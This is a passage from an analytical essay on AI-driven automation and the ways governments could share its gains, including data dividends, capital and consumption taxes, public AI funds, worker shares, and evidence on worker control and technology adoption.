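People outside the United States also wrote much of the text that trains AI models. If the $4.7 billion a year were split among all 8 billion people, each would get less than 60 cents. If it went only to rightsholders of the 440,490 claimed books, they would get about $10,700 per book. A data dividend can therefore provide a meaningful income to a limited group of contributors or a token payment to everyone.

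Other AI companies would add to the total, and revenue is growing fast. But to pay each American $1,000 a year from a 10% share, the industry would need $3.4 trillion in annual revenue, about 73 times Anthropic's figure. A share of revenue is also a heavy charge on a company with thin profits. If Anthropic kept 20 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, the 10% share would take half of that profit.

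### Prolific contributors

Paying people according to their contribution can make incomes more unequal. Vincent and colleagues simulated dividends for ten datasets and measured their inequality with the Gini index, which runs from 0 when everyone receives the same to 100 when one person receives everything. Some of the simulated dividends scored about 80, compared with 39.1 for US incomes.

Two choices caused most of the inequality. The first was paying a fixed amount per review, which, in collections of Yelp and Amazon reviews, heavily favoured the few people who had written a large share of them. The second was the method of turning a contribution's effect into money. In one dataset on incomes, a formula that rewarded any large effect on the model, good or bad, gave the typical man 2.5 times as much as the typical woman.

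Better formulas can avoid this. When Vincent and colleagues added up the effects of all a person's reviews before calculating the payment, the index fell to no more than 1.6, which is close to a flat dividend. An equal payment to each contributor would be simpler still. Their experiments used small models that sort data into categories, so the exact figures are a poor guide to large language models, but people also contribute very unequal amounts of online writing.

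Payments also change what people submit. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* warns that contributors may upload large amounts of AI-generated material to collect a bigger share. A platform would need reliable software to detect this material, or it would end up paying for uploads that make its data worse.

### Privacy and synthetic data

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, objects in *Companies are selling worker data to train AI* that a market in worker data would encourage employers to collect as much as they can and keep it forever. Removing names may not protect workers, since a buyer could still identify people by combining the records with other information. Legislators in Washington state want to ban sales of workplace records even with names removed (Wilkins, 2026, *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*).

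Supporters of payment can reply that employers already collect the data, and that workers would be safer if they controlled its use. That argument works for an actor who licenses a voice, but less well for a chat message, because one person's consent also exposes the other. This gives decisions by an elected council an advantage over individual sales. As Ajunwa concedes, though, even a council may accept money now without understanding how the data will be used later.

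AI companies may also need less human data as they train models on synthetic data, which other models produce. Dai and colleagues cite evidence that a model can deteriorate when trained repeatedly on its own output. In their paper's model, fresh human writing doesn't fully prevent this, because people who rely on AI tools produce increasingly similar work. That would make original writing more valuable to AI companies. This argument is less convincing for mathematics and programming, where software can check a model's answers without a human example.

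A data dividend could pay people for data they have already supplied, even if companies no longer need it. But those people could not bargain by withholding their data, so they would depend on a law to make companies pay.

### When payment speeds up replacement

Paying creators can lead a company to replace more of their work with AI. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform like Shutterstock that sells two creators' images alongside images from an AI trained on their work. In the model, a creator who leaves takes her training data with her.

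Suppose it costs the less popular creator $1,000 a year to stay on the platform. If the platform pays nothing for data, it has to price the creators' images so that she earns at least $1,000 from sales. If it pays her $1,200 a year from AI revenue, she stays even if she sells nothing. In the model, the platform then raises the price of human-made images to push her customers towards AI, even though the AI is no better or cheaper than before. As AI improves, the more popular creator eventually loses all her sales too.

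Both creators still end up with more money, but customers end up worse off, and a requirement to pay can reduce the platform's profit. In this model, data payments therefore protect creators' incomes but not their work, and the effect depends on the platform's need to keep the creators. An AI company that has already bought a novelist's books doesn't have that reason to care whether the novelist can still make a living.

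## The case for leaving ownership alone

A government can share the gains from automation without changing who owns the machines. It would let firms automate as they liked, tax the gains, and spend the money on people who lost out. In the insurer example, a higher tax on all profits would take part of the extra $9 million that goes to the insurer's owners, which a fund of AI shares would miss. But governments now rely heavily on taxing wages, so automation could reduce their revenue just as more people need help.

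### Taxes that outlast wages

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) work out which taxes would still raise money if machines could do nearly all paid work. They divide the transition into two stages.

In the first stage, people earn little from work but still buy most of what the economy produces. Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on taxing consumption, because a wage tax raises less as the labour share falls. A 30% wage tax would raise about 17% of national income when the labour share is 57%, but only 3% when the share is 10%.

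A lasting consumption tax also reaches wealth that people already have. Someone with $1 million in savings who faces a 25% sales tax can buy $800,000 worth of goods. If she waits until her savings reach $2 million, she can buy $1.6 million worth. She loses a fifth either way, so the tax gives her no reason to stop saving. A tax on investment income penalises waiting. If she earns 5% a year, a 20% tax on that income leaves her with a quarter less after 30 years than she would have had without it, and 44% less after 60.

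Korinek and Lockwood therefore advise against taxing the "normal" return, the minimum investors need to make an investment worthwhile. They would tax anything above it, which economists call rent. If investors need $8 million a year from a data centre and it earns $20 million, a government could take half of the other $12 million without stopping the project. But in practice, one very profitable project may have to make up for several that failed. A tax that lets firms deduct investment immediately, but not interest, would in theory fall only on rents, provided the government also shared in losses. Current US tax law allows both deductions.

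In the second stage, AI systems use a growing share of output for their own purposes, such as building more computers, and a tax on human consumption doesn't cover that share. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing AI capital to harvesting, because whatever the government takes this year cannot grow for next year. In the simplest version of their model, the best annual tax rate on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. On $100 trillion of capital, that would raise $4 trillion a year, if people could still make the AI systems pay.

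Korinek and Lockwood don't oppose public ownership. They list sovereign wealth funds and widely distributed AI shares as useful preparation, because shares would pay most if AI did far better than expected. They also disclose that Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

Governments may have time to change their taxes. ITIF (2026) starts from a US labour share of 57% and tax revenue of $4.7 trillion, which economic growth would normally lift to $4.9 trillion a year later. Revenue would fall below its starting level only if the labour share dropped to about 52% in that single year, and another year of growth would make up the loss. Over the past 73 years, the share has fallen by an average of only 0.1% a year. But this calculation covers only revenue, which would need to rise if millions more people claimed benefits.

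### A global tax on capital

A consumption tax takes little from people who reinvest most of their income, so it does little to stop large fortunes from growing. Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that after full automation the people who hold such fortunes would eventually own almost everything.

Trammell and Patel say that inequality caused by saving has corrected itself until now. As in Herbert Simon's argument, labour is harder to expand than machinery, so when rich people buy more machines, wages rise and the return on machines falls. As evidence, they cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the US economy. Robots that need no workers would remove this correction, and nearly all income would go to the robots' owners.

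Ownership is already far more unequal than income. In the United States, the Gini index of inequality is 42 for income before redistribution, 75 for wealth and over 90 for ownership of listed shares. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, and Trammell and Patel expect ordinary houses to gain little from automation. They suggest the index for income could reach 95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 63, in South Africa in 2014.

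In reality, rich people tend to save more of their income and earn higher returns, partly because they can buy into private companies. Suppose one family has 100 times as much wealth as another. The richer family earns 7% a year and reinvests all of it, while the poorer one earns 5% and spends half of that return. After 50 years, the richer family has more than 850 times as much wealth. An annual wealth tax of about 4.2% on the richer family would keep the ratio at 100.

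Trammell and Patel conclude that a steeply progressive global tax on capital or capital income would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. Albrecht (2026) replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that their argument mixes several questions, including how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax on capital. Today workers may pay part of such a tax, because it can reduce investment and so lower wages. In a fully automated economy they would have few wages left to lose, so this objection would matter less. Trammell and Patel's argument depends much more on full automation, and they accept that the labour share could even rise if some important work still needed people.

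### Taxing half or owning half

In their September 2026 survey of redistribution policies, Growiec and colleagues compare a tax on capital income with universal basic capital, which would give everyone a right to part of the income from capital. Suppose machines do all the work and an economy has two people, one with $190,000 a year from capital and the other with $10,000. A 50% tax on capital income, shared equally, leaves them with $145,000 and $55,000. If the government instead moves half of each person's capital into a fund that they own equally, they receive the same amounts.

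Growiec and colleagues still prefer universal basic capital. Under the tax, the original owners keep their machines, so they can hide income, move capital abroad or lobby against higher payments. A cash payment also has to rise as the economy grows. If it started at 10% of average income and never rose while the economy grew 10% a year, it would be worth 1.5% of average income after 20 years. A share of capital would grow automatically, but people could not be allowed to sell it freely, because ownership would then become concentrated again.

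These concerns are reasonable but political, and the researchers call their comparison of the owners' incentives speculative. Owners could also lobby against the fund. A government can raise or lower a tax as it learns how much AI is changing incomes, which is a practical advantage.

Growiec and colleagues find that a consumption tax reduces inequality less than a capital tax, because it also falls on people who own little. They expect full automation to send most income to the owners of hardware, so they think only policies that share this income would have a large lasting effect. They also discuss a plan for the state to cap production of computing hardware and robots, auction permits to build them, and pay the proceeds to citizens. Companies would pay before building anything, so the charge would be harder to avoid than a later tax on profits.

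### Insurance that pays only if jobs disappear

Some plans would delay large payments until there is evidence of harm. Anthropic (2026) proposes different policies for three levels of disruption, distinguished mainly by the unemployment rate.

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5%, with frequent job changes | Investment accounts for all Americans, temporary top-ups for people who take lower-paid work, tax credits for firms that move staff into new roles |
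| About 10% | Automatic extensions of unemployment benefit, payments to people who have used up their benefits, rules to slow the loss of jobs |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support and new taxes, possibly with a basic income or an AI wealth fund |

If the top-up covered half the difference in pay, a claims handler who moved from a $60,000 job to a $45,000 one would receive $7,500 a year until the top-up ended. Investment accounts would help much more slowly. At a 5% return, $1,000 would grow to $1,629 in ten years. Anthropic accepts that such accounts can't make up for a permanent job loss that happens soon.

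At 10% unemployment, Anthropic would support government rules and incentives that manage how quickly firms displace workers, provided they apply to every firm. That goes well beyond taxing the gains, and is surprising from a company that sells the technology. But Anthropic does not explain what the rules would require. For the highest level, it lists possible taxes, including levies on tokens, but says it is not yet ready to advocate specific policies. It also doesn't say whether "historical peaks" means the roughly 25% unemployment of 1933 or the nearly 15% of April 2020.

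Alex Bores, a New York legislator, launched a similar plan while running for Congress, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). He compares it to fire insurance. In *AI Is Moving Fast*, Bores says payments would start after a sustained fall in the share of people working or looking for work, a squeeze on wages in affected industries, or a rapid rise in AI-driven productivity without matching job growth. The money would go to direct payments, training and AI oversight.

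These triggers detect some harm that the unemployment rate misses. If 95 people in a town have jobs and the other five give up looking, official unemployment falls from 5% to zero even though nobody has found work. But labor force participation also falls when a population ages, and officials would struggle to tell how much of a rise in productivity came from AI. Bores sets no numerical thresholds in the article, so Congress would have to set them.

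He would fund the plan with a token tax, smaller write-offs for AI that replaces workers, and warrants in leading AI companies. A warrant is a right to buy new shares at a fixed price. Suppose a company has 1 billion shares worth $100 each, and the government can buy 100 million more at $500 each. If the company's value rises from $100 billion to $400 billion, the warrants pay nothing. If it reaches $1 trillion, the government gains about $45 billion.

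Warrants would cost existing shareholders much less than handing over half the company today. But they have the same weakness as a fund of AI shares, because they would pay nothing if competition passed the gains from AI to customers.

Both plans still depend on early political decisions. Bores argues that Congress should act now because AI companies will be harder to tax once they are extremely rich. Those companies could then lobby to weaken the triggers before anyone received a payment.

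### Publicly built AI

In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier would rather give the public its own AI than shares in private companies. They warn that a government with a large stake in Nvidia would want the company to sell more chips, even if that harmed society. They propose taxes to share the money and an "AI Public Option" to influence the technology. Public institutions would build and run AI models, and private companies would have to match their standards to win customers.

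Sanders and Schneier give the example of Apertus, a language model that Swiss public researchers trained on appropriately licensed data, using a public supercomputer. They rate it far above the leading American models for openness, sustainability and compliance with European law, but concede that it can't seriously compete with them on performance. A weaker model may be good enough for routine public services, but it would put little pressure on companies whose customers want the most capable AI.

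A better public model could lower prices without helping displaced workers. If the insurer paid $1 million a year to use one instead of $3 million for a private licence, its owners would gain another $2 million, but the 200 claims handlers would still lose their jobs. Cheaper AI would also encourage other insurers to automate.

Sanders and Schneier argue that dependence on oil companies has held back Norway's climate policy, and they blame the sovereign wealth fund's stakes in those companies. But the state manages its best-known stake, 67% of the energy company Equinor, separately from the fund. The broader point about dependence is sound, but it also applies to taxes. A government that paid for hospitals with a tax on AI profits would also have a reason to protect those profits.

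### Baker's case against an AI fund

In *Just Say No to Bernie Sanders’s AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the left-wing economist Dean Baker, of the Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), argues that AI is probably in a massive bubble. At its peak, Nvidia was worth about 20% of US GDP, while Microsoft peaked at less than 6% in the technology bubble of the 1990s. In a later article for CEPR, Baker warns that a fund could pour public money into AI shares, raise their price, and let billionaires sell at the top.

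*The Criticisms of Bernie’s AI Wealth Fund Idea Don’t Hold Up* (Jacobin, 2026), a reply reprinted from the left-wing think tank People's Policy Project (2026), points out that Sanders would take shares as a tax rather than buy them. This answers Baker's warning about public money, since dilution would lower the price of the shares, but not his other complaint, that talk of an AI fund supports the industry's sales pitch by treating mass job losses as likely.

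Baker's strongest objection is that the fund would let President Trump steer AI companies and reward his friends. The People's Policy Project replies that Trump already pressures companies the government has no stake in, and has done little with those it does own. During his first term, he stopped the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity company, from outsourcing some IT jobs. More recently, he used a special government share in U.S. Steel to keep an Illinois plant open.

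These examples offer limited reassurance, because controlling an electricity company is worth much less than controlling half the votes in the leading AI developers. Baker also writes that the Supreme Court has let the president choose who runs every agency except the Federal Reserve. If so, the rule in Sanders's bill that commissioners can be removed only for misconduct or poor performance might not protect them. The People's Policy Project values public ownership because it gives officials quick, detailed control, which is what worries Baker.

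Baker writes that there is "zero evidence" in the data that AI is displacing a huge share of workers, and he points to weak productivity growth. Productivity is a sensible test, because a country that produces as much with far fewer workers must produce more per hour of work. Graham and Janis (2026) reported in August that Baker still thought the data did not match the hype.

But quarterly productivity figures can't detect smaller job losses. The job cuts that employers blamed on AI in the first 11 months of 2026 amount to less than 0.1% of American jobs, so even if AI caused all of them, the effect on national productivity would be too small to see. Anthropic's framework cites studies in which employment grew more slowly for entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. The labour share also fell to a record low in the second quarter of 2026, though many other forces affect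 it. In Senate testimony, Rinehart (2026) said that AI's large gains on individual tasks do not automatically raise measured productivity or wages. Baker is right that the national data don't show mass displacement, but there are signs of harm to particular groups.

If AI does displace workers, Baker would respond with stricter antitrust enforcement, competition from Chinese AI, a shorter working week and a stronger corporate tax. If AI made every worker 25% more productive, a firm could produce as much as before with four-fifths of its staff, or it could keep everyone and cut the working week from 40 hours to 32. A shorter week would help where AI speeds up a job, but not where it replaces the job entirely.

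Baker's corporate tax comes close to public ownership. Every corporation would give the government nonvoting shares in proportion to the tax rate, so a 25% tax would mean a 25% stake. The government would receive dividends and share buybacks on the same terms as other shareholders, so companies would gain nothing by hiding profits from the tax office. If the insurer paid out its extra $9 million, the public would get $2.25 million. The plan therefore reaches firms that use AI as well as those that sell it, without giving politicians control of them. But if companies kept their profits, the government would have to wait for its money.

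Nolan, in *An AI-Funded Sovereign Wealth Fund Is Dangerous*, argues that the federal government does not need a fund because it issues its own currency. The government can indeed send out cheques without a fund. But if the owners of AI kept all their income and also spent freely, the government might still need to tax them to prevent inflation.

### Whether one country can act alone

Companies and investors can avoid some of these taxes by moving. A developer can run its models in foreign data centres, and a rich investor can emigrate. Consumption taxes are harder to avoid this way because governments charge them where the customer lives. Growiec and colleagues think universal basic capital might cause less capital flight than high capital taxes, but that it too would work better with international agreement.

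*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, which the computer scientist Leonard Wossnig completed in June 2026, compares the options for a country that imports its AI. He simulated 2,000 households, a business sector, a government and foreign owners over 600 periods. Every payment in the model is income for someone else, so money can't disappear from the accounts.

Robots gradually take over routine work and AI takes over office work. Competition keeps profits on robots low, but a foreign company owns the AI and charges a licence fee well above its costs. The excess is a rent equal to about 13% of the country's output. Corporate tax misses almost all of it because local businesses deduct the fee as an expense.

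| Policy in the importing country | Revenue, % of output | Foreign share of capital | Wealth inequality (Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax on AI or robots | 0 | 69% | 54.4 |
| 15% robot tax | 1.5 | 64% | 54.0 |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% | 53.5 |
| 30% tax on the rent as it leaves, shared among residents | 4.0 | 40% | 50.6 |
| Robot tax and AI levy, with computing at home | 5.2 | 48% | 53.1 |

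The robot tax raises little because it does not apply to the AI company's rent. The levy on AI revenue still raises about 3.7% of output even if four-fifths of the computing moves abroad, because it is charged on domestic sales.

Without taxes, the foreign company uses its profits to buy local businesses and ends up with most of the country's capital. If it instead spends all its profits on goods to take home, its share of local capital falls to zero, but output is about a quarter lower because less is invested locally.

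If the AI company responds to taxes by offering less AI, output falls to about four-fifths of its untaxed level, which would be a very large loss for taxes that raise only a few percent of output. Wossnig calls the size of this effect illustrative. He also assumes that the rent will exist in the future, since leading AI companies were still losing money when he wrote. The policies ranked in the same order when he varied the size of the rent, but a 30% tax on outgoing fees would exceed what most tax treaties allow.

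In a simpler version of the model, Wossnig compared wealth taxes with public funds. The Gini index for wealth was 63 with no government, 58 with an income tax and a universal income, and about 15 with a wealth tax. Most of the improvement came from the first percentage point of the wealth tax, even though rich people in the model hid some of their wealth and moved some abroad. The result probably overstates what a real wealth tax could do, because owners in the model hand over shares without any fall in price.

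The public fund ran out of money, but it was paired with a 15% income tax that was too low to pay for the universal income the government had promised. Any government with the same budget would have failed, so the fund's failure is not evidence against public ownership. The wealth tax also changed ownership, because the government collected part of it in shares and gradually built up a large public stake.

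In a country that is home to the AI company, the profits stay but go to people who already own capital, and the Gini index is about 60 instead of 54. A 5% wealth tax brings it back to about 54, because the owners live where the government can tax them.

Countries without a leading developer therefore have fewer choices. Britain cannot take half of OpenAI's shares the way Congress might, though it could tax the company's British sales. It has charged some digital companies 2% of their revenue since 2020, and such taxes have caused disputes with the United States. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal under which each company would instead give a country shares in proportion to its sales there. If a company owed 20% of its equity worldwide and made 5% of its sales in Britain, Britain would receive 1% of the company.

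Poorer countries would receive much less under that rule because they buy less AI. They may also lose their main way of catching up. Trammell and Patel explain that poor countries have grown faster than rich ones in recent decades by importing equipment that made their plentiful workers more productive. If machines can run without workers, a country's income will depend mostly on how much capital it already has.

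## Does ownership change how much firms automate?

Taxes and public funds share the gains from automation after firms have replaced their workers. Some supporters of wider ownership hope it will also change how much firms automate, because they expect different owners to make different choices. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine how several policies, including worker shares, would affect automation. In the model, firms automate so much that they reduce their own profits, and giving workers part of those profits hardly reduces automation.

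### The customers that firms lose

Suppose seven firms sell to the same customers, who include their own workers. One firm pays a worker $60,000 a year and could have AI do her task for $18,000, so replacing her saves $42,000. A new job or benefits replace 30% of her lost pay, which leaves her $42,000 a year worse off. She spends half her income on the seven firms' products, so their combined sales fall by $21,000. The firms divide the market equally, so the one that dismissed her loses only $3,000 in sales, while its six rivals together lose $18,000.

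The firm weighs its $42,000 saving against its own $3,000 loss and has no reason to count the $18,000 that falls on the other firms, which economists call an externality. But AI is harder to install for some tasks than for others. In this example, the installation cost rises steadily from almost nothing for the easiest task to $60,000 for the hardest. Each firm automates until that cost reaches $39,000, which covers 65% of its tasks. If each firm counted the sales lost by all seven, it would stop at $21,000, or 35% of tasks.

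The table gives the same example in the model's own terms, with the wage set to 1.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| s | What a firm saves by automating one task (the wage of 1 minus an AI cost of 0.3) | 0.7 |
| λ | The part of their income that workers spend on the firms' products | 0.5 |
| ℓ | The sales that all the firms together lose per automated task (λ × the 70% of pay that the worker does not recover) | 0.35 |
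| N | The number of competing firms | 7 |
| k | How quickly installation costs rise from one task to the next | 1 |
| ε | The fraction of profits that firms share with workers | 0 at first |

The rate that each firm chooses is

(s − ℓ/N) / k = (0.7 − 0.05) / 1 = 65%,

and the rate that would give the firms the highest combined profit is

(s − ℓ) / k = (0.7 − 0.35) / 1 = 35%.

A firm's best choice doesn't depend on what its rivals do, so foresight doesn't help. A firm that held back alone would give up savings while its rivals' layoffs still shrank its sales. At the 35% rate, automation adds $3,675 to annual profit for each original job and cuts workers' total income by 24.5%. At the 65% rate, it adds only $975 and cuts their income by 45.5%.

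More competition makes the problem worse. A monopolist would bear the whole loss of sales and stop at 35%, while firms in a very crowded market would automate almost 70%. Even the 35% benchmark is high, because it counts only profits. A planner who gave workers' income a third of the weight and profits two-thirds would allow no automation in this example.

### Worker shares, profit taxes and public stakes

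Worker shares affect automation in the model only through spending. Once the automation rate passes 35%, further automation lowers the firms' combined profit. If workers receive part of that profit, the drop reduces their spending, so each firm loses slightly more sales when it automates. In the formula for each firm's choice, N becomes N − λε(N − 1). If workers receive half of all profits, this expression equals 5.5 and the automation rate falls to 63.6%. If they receive all profits, it equals 4 and the rate falls to 61.25%.

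| Arrangement | Tasks automated |
|---|---|
| Owners keep all profits | 65% |
| Workers receive 20% of profits, as in the Sanders plans | 64.5% |
| Workers receive half of profits | 63.6% |
| Workers receive all profits | 61.25% |
| A profit tax at any rate below 100% | 65% |
| One owner controls four of the seven firms | 50% at those four |
| A tax of 0.30 ($18,000) per automated task | 35% |

Firms in the model would never share profits voluntarily. If a firm gave its workers a dollar, they would spend 50 cents of it, mostly at six rival firms, and the firm would get back about seven cents in extra sales. Real companies do offer workers shares, partly for tax breaks and partly in the hope that they will work harder, but the model leaves out both motives.

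A tax of $18,000 per task closes the gap because it equals the sales that rivals lose for each task automated. This would be a 100% tax that doubles the price of the AI, whereas the robot tax models described earlier mostly support rates of 10% or less. Officials would also have to know how many tasks each firm had automated.

By contrast, a tax on profits doesn't change how much a firm automates if the tax treats all costs alike. If automating one more task adds $1,000 to a firm's profit, a 50% tax leaves it with $500, which is still a gain. The choice that gives the highest profit before tax also gives the highest profit after it. The US corporate tax doesn't treat all costs alike, because it allows faster write-offs for some investments than for others.

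Like a profit tax, a public fund with nonvoting shares would take a fixed fraction of profit, so it should also leave the automation rate at 65%. This is an inference, because Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do not model a public fund. It relies on their assumption that a profit tax yields a fixed sum for the public to spend, which no firm's decision can alter. But they let workers' profit shares rise and fall with profits, and a fund's dividends would vary too. If citizens received half the profits and spent half of that on the firms' products, the formula for worker shares would apply, and the rate would be 63.6%. On either assumption, a passive stake would do very little to slow automation.

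Control over several firms would reduce automation much more. An owner who ran four of the seven firms would consider how automation at each one reduced sales at the other three, and would automate 50% of tasks at all four. An owner of all seven would choose 35%. The fund in Sanders's bill could not legally coordinate competitors in this way, and it would hold no shares in many of the firms that lay off workers.

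### How much the model can support

The example probably exaggerates what worker shares can do. A group of firms that received half of workers' spending would have to resemble the whole consumer economy, which has far more than seven firms. With 1,000 firms, giving workers half of all profits would lower the automation rate by about a hundredth of a percentage point. Shares also affect automation in the basic model only because workers buy the firms' products and owners do not. If owners also spent half their profits on those products, the automation rate would be 61.25% before any shares were transferred, and transferring shares to workers who spent the same fraction would not change it.

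The case for a tax on automation depends on how much dismissed workers earn afterwards. Firms would automate the right amount if these workers' new jobs paid as much as their old ones, and too little if the new jobs paid more. The model covers a single period and has no central bank that could cut interest rates when spending fell.

It is also unclear how the argument applies to very capable AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that more productive AI widens the gap, because each firm also automates to take customers from its rivals. But AI may also become easier to install. If k fell from 1 to 0.35 in the example, both formulas would give 100%, so firms would automate everything and their owners would have no reason to regret it. The case for protecting workers would then have to rest on the workers' own interests, because limiting automation would no longer benefit the firms jointly.

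The model predicts that profits will fall during mass layoffs, which would be hard to explain with standard theories of cost-saving technology. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that AI has not yet displaced enough workers to test this prediction. They describe a weakness in how markets work and do not claim that a crisis has begun.

The model's main limit on the question of ownership is that workers receive profits but make no decisions. Even when workers receive all the profits, someone else decides how much to automate and considers only profit.

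### Firms that workers run

If workers instead controlled one of the seven firms and counted a dismissed colleague's losses as their own, they would automate no tasks. Replacing a colleague would save the firm $42,000 but cost her the same amount, leaving nothing to pay for installation. This extends the original model, but it suggests that control could matter far more than a share of the profits.

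However, workers who control a firm may not take into account the losses of a colleague who leaves. In 1958 the economist Benjamin Ward published a model of a labour-managed firm, inspired by Yugoslavia's worker-run companies. The firm maximises income per member instead of total profit, so it benefits from admitting a new member only if she adds more than the average member already receives. Ward found that such a firm might even shrink when the price of its product rose, because each member's share of the higher income could exceed what an additional member contributed.

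Ward's reasoning about hiring also applies to machines. Suppose 100 members share $8 million a year, or $80,000 each, while the going wage for their work is $50,000. A machine can do one member's job for $60,000 a year. An investor-owned firm that paid the going wage would not buy it. But if 40 members left without compensation and machines took their places, the remaining 60 would share $5.6 million after paying for the machines, or about $93,000 each. They would gain from any machine that cost less than $80,000 a year.

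A remark in Jack Moriarty's American Compass essay fits this logic. Michael Quarrey, a vice president of the manufacturer Web Industries, says some worker-owners like machines that can run overnight and don't receive a share of the profits.

The members might vote differently if nobody knew who would have to leave, or if they had to compensate those who did. Suppose a departing member can earn $35,000 elsewhere. With the $60,000 machines, the original 100 people would have $7 million between them instead of $8 million, so they would be better off not buying them. They would buy a machine only if it cost less than $35,000. Worker control could therefore lead to either more or less automation than investor ownership, depending on who votes and what people keep when they leave. Members could also avoid the conflict by waiting for colleagues to retire and then buying machines instead of admitting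 replacements.

### Worker directors in Germany

Another theory predicts that worker control will reduce investment of every kind. Suppose a firm buys a machine for $1 million that will bring in $1.1 million but could be resold for only $400,000 once installed. If workers can then bargain for a fifth of the $700,000 difference, they take $140,000 and the owners recover only $960,000. Owners who foresee this won't buy the machine. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

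German company law provides a good test of this theory. From 1952, stock corporations generally had to let workers elect a third of the supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses executives and often approves large investments. A reform abolished the rule for smaller corporations founded on or after August 10, 1994, but kept it for existing ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) compares corporations founded within two years of that date. Companies could not choose which rule applied to them once the law had changed, so the comparison is much less vulnerable to selection bias than a survey of firms that chose to give workers a voice.

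The corporations with worker directors did not invest less. Their fixed assets per worker, which include buildings and patents as well as machines, were about 56% to 80% higher, depending on the comparison. These estimates are imprecise, so the true effect could be close to zero. The difference in total fixed assets was similar in size but not statistically significant. Jäger and colleagues found no evidence that employment fell, and pay was at most slightly higher.

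They suggest that worker directors may take a longer view than shareholders or make it easier for owners and staff to cooperate. Another possibility is that worker directors help managers expand the company at the expense of dividends.

These results are strong evidence against the fear that a minority of worker directors will deprive a firm of capital. They are less informative about automation, because a company can have more equipment per worker without having replaced anyone. Most of the companies had fewer than 500 employees, and shareholders kept two-thirds of the board seats. The Warren and Sanders plans would give workers a somewhat larger share of board seats.

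### Employee representatives and robots

Works councils and workplace unions are closer to the decision to automate, since managers often have to consult them about dismissals and new equipment. In *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023) studied a 2019 survey of more than 20,000 European workplaces, about a quarter of which had some official form of employee representation. Overall, 7% of workplaces used robots and 45% used software that analyses data to improve production or services. After allowing for differences such as size, industry and country, workplaces with representatives were 1.4 percentage points more likely to use robots and 3.8 points more likely to use the software.

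Such a survey cannot show that representation caused the difference, so Belloc and colleagues also used an Italian rule that gives workers the right to set up a representative body in firms with more than 15 employees. Firms just above and just below that size should otherwise be similar. Representation had no significant effect on robot purchases but raised investment in advanced digital tools by 6 percentage points. Firms above the cut-off also did more training, with no clear change in hiring or departures.

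Belloc and colleagues conclude that employee representatives probably encourage technology that works alongside people. In the survey, the link between representation and technology largely disappeared once they accounted for representatives' influence on training, work organisation and information sharing. Representation was also more closely linked to robots where more people did unpleasant or physically demanding work, which employees may be glad to hand over.

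Not all the evidence agrees. A 2019 study by Genz and others, cited by Belloc and colleagues, found that works councils reduced the use of digital technology in German plants, except where many workers did physically demanding jobs. Burdin finds that employee representation in Europe goes with greater use of digital monitoring, a technology with little obvious appeal to workers.

Claims handlers have less reason to welcome software than welders have to welcome a robot that takes over dangerous work. The Italian result also comes from very small firms, where worker representatives may know everyone whose job is at risk. The representatives did not need to own shares, and neither study covers workers who could veto a machine.

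### Layoffs in employee-owned firms

American evidence on layoffs concerns workers who own shares but usually have much less say. *How Did Employee Ownership Firms Weather the Last Two Recessions?*, by Kurtulus and Kruse, covers US companies from 1999 to 2011. According to Rutgers School of Management and Labor Relations' *Employee Ownership Companies Laid Off Half as Many Workers as Other Firms* (2017), the study used data on more than 8,000 listed companies, and those with employee ownership made half as many layoffs as the others in that period's two recessions.

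Kruse thinks the most likely explanation is higher productivity, which would reduce these companies' need to cut jobs. But employee-owned firms also hired more slowly when unemployment was low, so their staff numbers varied less in both directions, according to *Employee ownership as an employment stabilizer* (2023), the Bureau of Labor Statistics' review of the book. This pattern partly resembles Ward's firm, whose members are reluctant to divide their income among more people, although workers at listed companies with employee share plans don't control hiring.

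The difference in layoffs and the longer survival of employee-owned firms may both arise partly because stable companies are more likely to offer shares. The survival finding was not statistically significant when Kurtulus and Kruse counted only bankruptcies and liquidations, not mergers.

How firms treat staff in a recession is an imperfect guide to how they will treat them when they automate. A firm that keeps its staff through a downturn can expect customers to return and will save the cost of hiring again. Keeping a claims handler whose work software has taken over brings no such saving. An employee-owned insurer might keep its handlers but stop recruiting new ones, which would protect existing owners while closing the occupation to young people.

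### Robots and AI in employee-owned plants

The most direct evidence comes from undated slides by Adrianto and Ben-Ner, *Corporate Governance, Ownership, and the Introduction of New Technology*, which compare US manufacturing plants from 2010 to 2022. Adrianto and Ben-Ner use the technical terms in a plant's job advertisements to infer whether it uses robots or AI. In 2022, about 2% of plants in firms with employee stock ownership plans (ESOPs) used robots, compared with less than 0.5% of other plants. For AI, the shares were 2.4% and 0.5%.

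Much of this gap may reflect the kind of company that has such a plan. The employee-owned firms had an average of 32 plants, compared with fewer than four for the others. Acemoglu and co-authors (2023) found that US firms that adopted AI and robots were already large and growing faster before the technologies became widely available, and that their employment trends changed little afterwards. A large, growing company could easily have both robots and a share plan without either having caused the other.

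Adrianto and Ben-Ner try to allow for this by controlling for industry, location, plant size, stock market listing and use of the other technology. They find that the odds of using robots were still about twice as high in employee-owned plants, but the remaining difference for AI was not statistically significant.

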